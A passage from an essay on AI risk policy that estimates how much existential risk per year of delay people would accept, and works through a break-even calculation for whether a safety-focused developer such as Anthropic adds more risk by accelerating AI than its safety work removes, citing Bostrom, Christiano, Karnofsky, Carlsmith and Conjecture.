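A heart patient can choose a dangerous operation for themselves, but an AI company would be accepting the risk on behalf of eight billion people. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom answers a similar objection from Kulveit by saying that the patient still needs to understand the trade-offs, whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

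### What exchange rates do people give?

In one online exchange, a participant gave an overall figure of 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year of delay. Another called this very aggressive, doubting that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01 percentage points.

Much of this disagreement was about a forecast. The first participant imagined that the American government had already delayed AI for years, and that each further year of waiting would carry about a 1% chance of a shock that left AI in worse hands. Without that danger, the first participant would accept only 0.002 points of risk, a fifth of what the second thought society would accept. Nearly all of the original 0.1 points was therefore an estimate of the risk of waiting, which belongs in the forecast. Subtracting that risk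 from the benefit of a delay and also requiring the benefit to exceed 0.1 points would count it twice.

The first participant agreed that governments today would not knowingly accept 0.1 points of risk, but was less sure about governments that understood the situation better and acted rationally. Governments seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce by making some sacrifices. People may also judge the same trade differently depending on how it is described. Adding 0.1 points of risk by speeding AI up may seem worse than failing to remove 0.1 points by slowing it down.

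Both 0.002 and 0.01 are far below the 0.53 points that follow from today's death rate. If the participants value lives lost during a delay as Bostrom does, the 0.01 figure implies that they think extinction is about 50 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and the 0.002 figure implies about 265 times as bad.

Another discussion considers a much higher threshold, under which slowing AI is worthwhile only if each year of delay lowers the risk of human extinction by more than one percentage point. One commenter replied that even people who hold this view should support far more caution than they are likely to get. Based on the commenter's forecasts, the view would probably justify waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, particularly if weaker, well-controlled AI could reduce deaths in the meantime. The commenter put the chance that the world would do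 anything close to this at about 7%. However, the view would not justify the very long pauses that some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have in mind.

### Agreeing on the forecast and disagreeing about the delay

Most of the estimates for a year before AGI existed were between 0.3 and 3 points. The next table shows whether a year's delay would be worthwhile at 0.3, 1 and 3 points. The figures from Bostrom's formula assume a 20% risk from AI.

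| Basis for the exchange rate | Added risk accepted per year, in points | Delay lowers risk by 0.3 points | By 1 point | By 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations count fully | 0.0000001 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| First participant, without shocks | 0.002 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Second participant's guess about society | 0.01 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| People alive today, at today's death rate | 0.53 | Don't wait | Wait | Wait |
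| The one-point view | 1 | Don't wait | Break-even | Wait |
| Bostrom's death rate, 3% discount rate | 1.3 | Don't wait | Don't wait | Wait |
| Bostrom's death rate, no discounting | 1.9 | Don't wait | Don't wait | Wait |
| The same death rate, 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 2.9 | Don't wait | Don't wait | Wait |

Suppose two people both forecast that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The one who would accept at most 0.01 points of added risk to have AI a year sooner should support the delay, and the one who uses Bostrom's death rate and would accept 1.9 points should oppose it. Better evidence would make them agree only if it moved their shared forecast below 0.01 points or above 1.9.

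People can also disagree about the forecast and still agree on what to do. Suppose one person expects a year's delay to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points and another expects 3 points. If neither would accept more than 0.1 points of added risk to have advanced AI a year sooner, both should want the delay. A more precise estimate of the risk per year would change little for them, and finding out whether a delay might backfire would be more useful. The exact forecast matters most to people who count mainly those alive today, because the added risk they would accept to have AI a year sooner falls within the range of published estimates.

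## How would the sum be done for a single developer?

Some companies build leading AI models partly because their founders think advanced AI will be safer if careful people help to build it. Such a developer does safety research and may improve its rivals' behaviour, but its products and spending also bring advanced AI closer. The cost in risk follows from the three inputs introduced at the start:

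added risk = initial acceleration in years × persistence × risk per year

### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

| Case | Initial acceleration | Persistence | Risk per year, in points | Added risk, in points | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half a month | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Middle | 1 month | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 9,600 |
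| High | 6 months | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 in 40 |

In the middle case, about eight days of the month are left when advanced AI arrives, and they add roughly 0.01 points.

Most of these inputs resemble published figures. Half a month and one month are close to Christiano's one to four weeks for ChatGPT, while six months is somewhat longer than the highest guess for a single company. Persistences of 0.1 and 1 are the ends of the range Christiano finds plausible. For risk per year, 0.1 points is lower than nearly all published estimates, 0.5 is between Lifland's two figures, and 5 is the low end of what the supporter of a two-year pause expects.

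The high case therefore combines a long acceleration with the risk per year lost at the very end of development. It makes sense only if the developer shortens that late period, for example by pushing the leader to cut a pause short. If the developer instead removed six months of ordinary time before AGI, when each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the added risk would be 0.5 points.

Christiano's estimate in weeks already allows for fading, so a calculation that starts from it should set persistence to 1. At 0.5 points a year, four weeks would then add 0.04 points to the risk, nearly four times the middle case.

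The high answer is 6,000 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 50.

### The break-even test

The developer makes the world safer only if its research, conduct or influence removes more risk than its acceleration adds. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, the developer would have to remove an eighth of it to offset the 2.5 percentage points added in the high case, which is a lot for one company. In the middle case it would have to offset only 0.01 points, or about one part in 2,000 of the risk.

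For research, the test doesn't always require knowing the risk per year. Suppose advanced AI is five years away, the safety field stays the same size, and a developer brings the arrival forward by six months. The field loses a tenth of its working time, so the developer would have to raise the field's output by 11% over the remaining four and a half years to make up for it. If a year matters only because of the research done in it, the 11% figure is the same whether a year is worth 0.1 points or 5, because a higher value increases the loss and the gain in the same proportion.

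In a field of about 600 people, 11% is about 67 additional researchers of average productivity. In the middle case, the developer needs to add only two or three to the field. If its researchers would have worked on safety elsewhere, the developer can take credit only for what its models and computing power let them do better. Extra researchers also can't make up for lost serial time, or for weeks lost after AGI exists.

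A developer's conduct matters most if it might be the first to build advanced AI. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being first, and its launch would be 5 percentage points less risky than that of the company it displaces. On average, this lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, which is about a hundred times the harm in the middle case but less than half the harm in the high case. A developer that abandons its precautions when rivals get close would reduce the risk by much less.

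The benefit of influencing rivals depends on what they would have done anyway. Suppose the developer invents a safety measure that removes one percentage point of risk once every leading company uses it, and that the others would have invented it a year later. The invention helps only if advanced AI arrives during that year. If the chance of that is 10%, the benefit is 0.1 points. Developers often say that somebody else would soon have made the same advance in capabilities. The same reasoning reduces the credit they can take for safety techniques, particularly ones that also make products more useful.

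Someone who wants the benefits of advanced AI sooner can weigh them against the added risk. For people alive today, at today's death rate, getting those benefits a year sooner would justify 0.53 points of added risk, so six months would justify about 0.27 points.

Passing the test means only that the developer is better than nothing. The same people and money might do more good at a research group that doesn't build leading models. One participant in an online discussion thought a safety-minded person working on capabilities at Anthropic would probably be good for the world, but recommended the job only to people unusually well suited to it, perhaps the top 10% or 20%.

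### Why the average is higher than the middle guess

The probability of catastrophe is an average over all the possible cases, weighted by how likely each one is, so a developer that is unsure about its inputs would understate the risk if it used only the middle case. If there is a 10% chance that the developer adds 2.5 points to the risk and a 90% chance that it adds nothing, the middle case is zero, but the developer adds 0.25 points overall.

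Suppose the low and middle cases above each have a 45% probability and the high case has 10%. The average is then 0.255 points, about 25 times the middle case, and the high case contributes 98% of it. If the high case has a probability of only 1%, the average is still about three times the middle case.

A smoother version uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the added risk follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice when several uncertain numbers multiply. The average is then higher than the median by a factor of

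mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. In a bell curve, the middle 90% of the probability spans 3.29 standard deviations. If the 90% interval for the added risk spans a factor of 1,000, then σ = ln(1,000)/3.29, or 2.1, and the mean is about nine times the median.

If the median added risk is 0.01 points, as in the middle case, the 90% interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.33 points and the mean is 0.09 points. The added risk has an 85% chance of being below this mean. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, so a developer learns more by examining those than by refining its best guess.

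These figures treat the three inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. If advanced AI is near, a shift has less time to fade and each lost month may matter more, so persistence and risk per year would both be high. But a very large burst of investment may run into chip shortages sooner, so a large initial shift could come with low persistence.

Three independent inputs, each with a 90% interval spanning a factor of 54, give the factor of 1,000. The table shows how the result changes if every pair of inputs has the same correlation instead. The last column caps each value of added risk at 10 points, because a lognormal distribution otherwise includes impossible values above 100.

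| Correlation between the logarithms of each pair | Span of the 90% interval | Mean added risk, in points | Mean with a ceiling of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 6,200 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 17,500 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The median is 0.01 points in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean is 82 times the median, or 31 times with the ceiling. The mean then depends heavily on how bad the worst case could be, so the choice of ceiling affects it more than anything known about the typical case.

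The benefits are uncertain too, so a developer has to average them in the same way. If the harm and the benefit were equally uncertain and both lognormal, comparing their medians would lead to the same conclusion as comparing their means. Using the means instead changes the conclusion when one is much more uncertain than the other. A lognormal distribution also can't go below zero, but acceleration might lower the risk. If there were a 20% chance that it lowered the risk by as much as it would otherwise raise it, the mean in the independent case would fall from 0.09 points to 0.06.

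### What developers and critics have estimated

Most of the published argument concerns Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and say their company puts safety first. In an online discussion in 2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The critic expected the effect to grow as AI sped up its own development.

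If all of those three to five months lasted, they would add 0.25 to 0.42 points of risk at a rate of one point per year, and up to 1.25 points at a rate of three. If only a tenth of that time lasted, it would add 0.03 to 0.04 points at the lower rate.

The person replying in that discussion objected that releasing a product some months earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months. The companies already active could work at nearly full speed in the months before GPT-4, and, as Christiano also argued, GPT-4 would have drawn investors' attention anyway. Releasing ChatGPT earlier also got policymakers' attention sooner, which may partly offset the harm because regulation takes calendar time. The same person had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, but thought another careful company would add much less of it once ChatGPT was out.

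The critic had a good reason to reject the usual claim that others would have done the same. In 2023, hardly anyone except OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at that level, so removing one might have let the other slow down. That reason is weaker now that leads are so short, because several companies could pressure OpenAI if Anthropic disappeared.

Another critic argues that nothing could make up for the harm done when people who later founded Anthropic led the rapid scaling of the GPT models at OpenAI and then started a competitor. This critic also believes that nobody can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. If so, safety research has almost no value, and a developer can't pass the break-even test through research. But extra time for research would also have almost no value, so most of the harm from acceleration would have to come from leaving governments less time to stop AI.

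Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, thinks the acceleration is small. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he predicts "a slight slowing down" if everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies, because plenty of others want to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress by itself, but thinks their absence would be bad overall.

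He gives no number for "slight", and even a small percentage can matter. If advanced AI were five years away and progress became 5% slower, it would arrive about three months later. If each year of delay lowered the risk by one percentage point, those three months would lower it by about 0.26 points. But this would be the combined effect of everyone who left, and any one developer would account for only part of it.

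Karnofsky sees three main benefits in having a careful company among the leaders. It can make safety measures practical enough for rivals to copy, push rivals to behave responsibly in order to compete for staff, and tell the world how powerful models behave. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also admits that he isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, weighs Anthropic's acceleration of AI against its benefits. He judges that Anthropic is good for the world on average, although he is less sure than he would like to be. The benefits he counts include alignment research on leading models, demonstrations of frightening behaviour, and support for regulation and pauses. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead because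 it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith wrote this shortly before starting work at Anthropic, so he too had a stake in the answer. But he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause somewhat supports that distrust.

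*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* concludes that Anthropic's release of the model probably wouldn't make OpenAI bring out its next model any sooner. The greater worry is that OpenAI, with a smaller lead, might test its models less thoroughly or invest less in alignment. The timing formula leaves out this harm. The post also says that Anthropic's position among the leading developers has improved OpenAI's alignment research and safety commitments in the past.

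Some of these assessments estimate how much a developer speeds up AI but not how much risk that adds. Others reach a conclusion without estimating either. No developer appears to have published the full calculation, which would include its lasting effect on the speed of AI progress, the risk added by each year of acceleration, and a comparable estimate of the risk its work removes.

### Should numbers this uncertain guide the decision?

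One could object that a range of 0.0004 to 2.5 points is too wide to be useful. A developer could choose inputs that justify what it already wanted to do, and the decimal places would make the choice look scientific. Many effects are also hard to quantify. For example, the critic who estimated three to five months argued that a new leading company attracts more investors by showing them that competition is possible. People can sometimes see this effect afterwards but can rarely calculate it beforehand.

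The usual reply is that any decision implies some view of the numbers. Suppose a developer expects to permanently bring advanced AI forward by three months and to remove 0.1 points of risk through its safety work. If it goes ahead to reduce risk, it is acting as if bringing AI forward by a year added less than 0.4 points of risk, whether or not it has done the calculation. Most published estimates for a year before AGI exists are between 0.3 and 3 points, so the developer should be able to explain why it prefers a figure near the bottom of that range.

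Working backwards also requires less precision, because the developer needs to know only whether a year is worth more or less than 0.4 points. If it expected to remove 2 points instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 8 points a year, and nearly every published estimate for ordinary time would favour going ahead. The argument would then be about whether the 2 points were believable.

The reply doesn't improve the inputs, though, and the people choosing them are rarely neutral. Conjecture points out that advancing AI brings money, prestige and publications, so people find arguments for it faster than against it. It concludes that the case for acceleration should be overwhelming, not just plausible.

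Conjecture adds that any group can advance AI without the others' agreement. Suppose ten careful developers each consider an acceleration that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 89%. A developer that finds no others who think an acceleration is justified should therefore doubt its own estimate. It could let outsiders choose the inputs to that estimate, or go ahead only if the expected benefit were several times the expected harm.

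Some people would reject the trade even if the benefit were clearly larger. Carlsmith distinguishes whether an action has good expected consequences from whether it is morally permissible, and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own while others continue.

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. A developer that passes the break-even test today could fail it later, because at Bostrom's rates, cutting a month from a three-month pause adds about 1.2 points of risk, more than 100 times the increase in the middle case.
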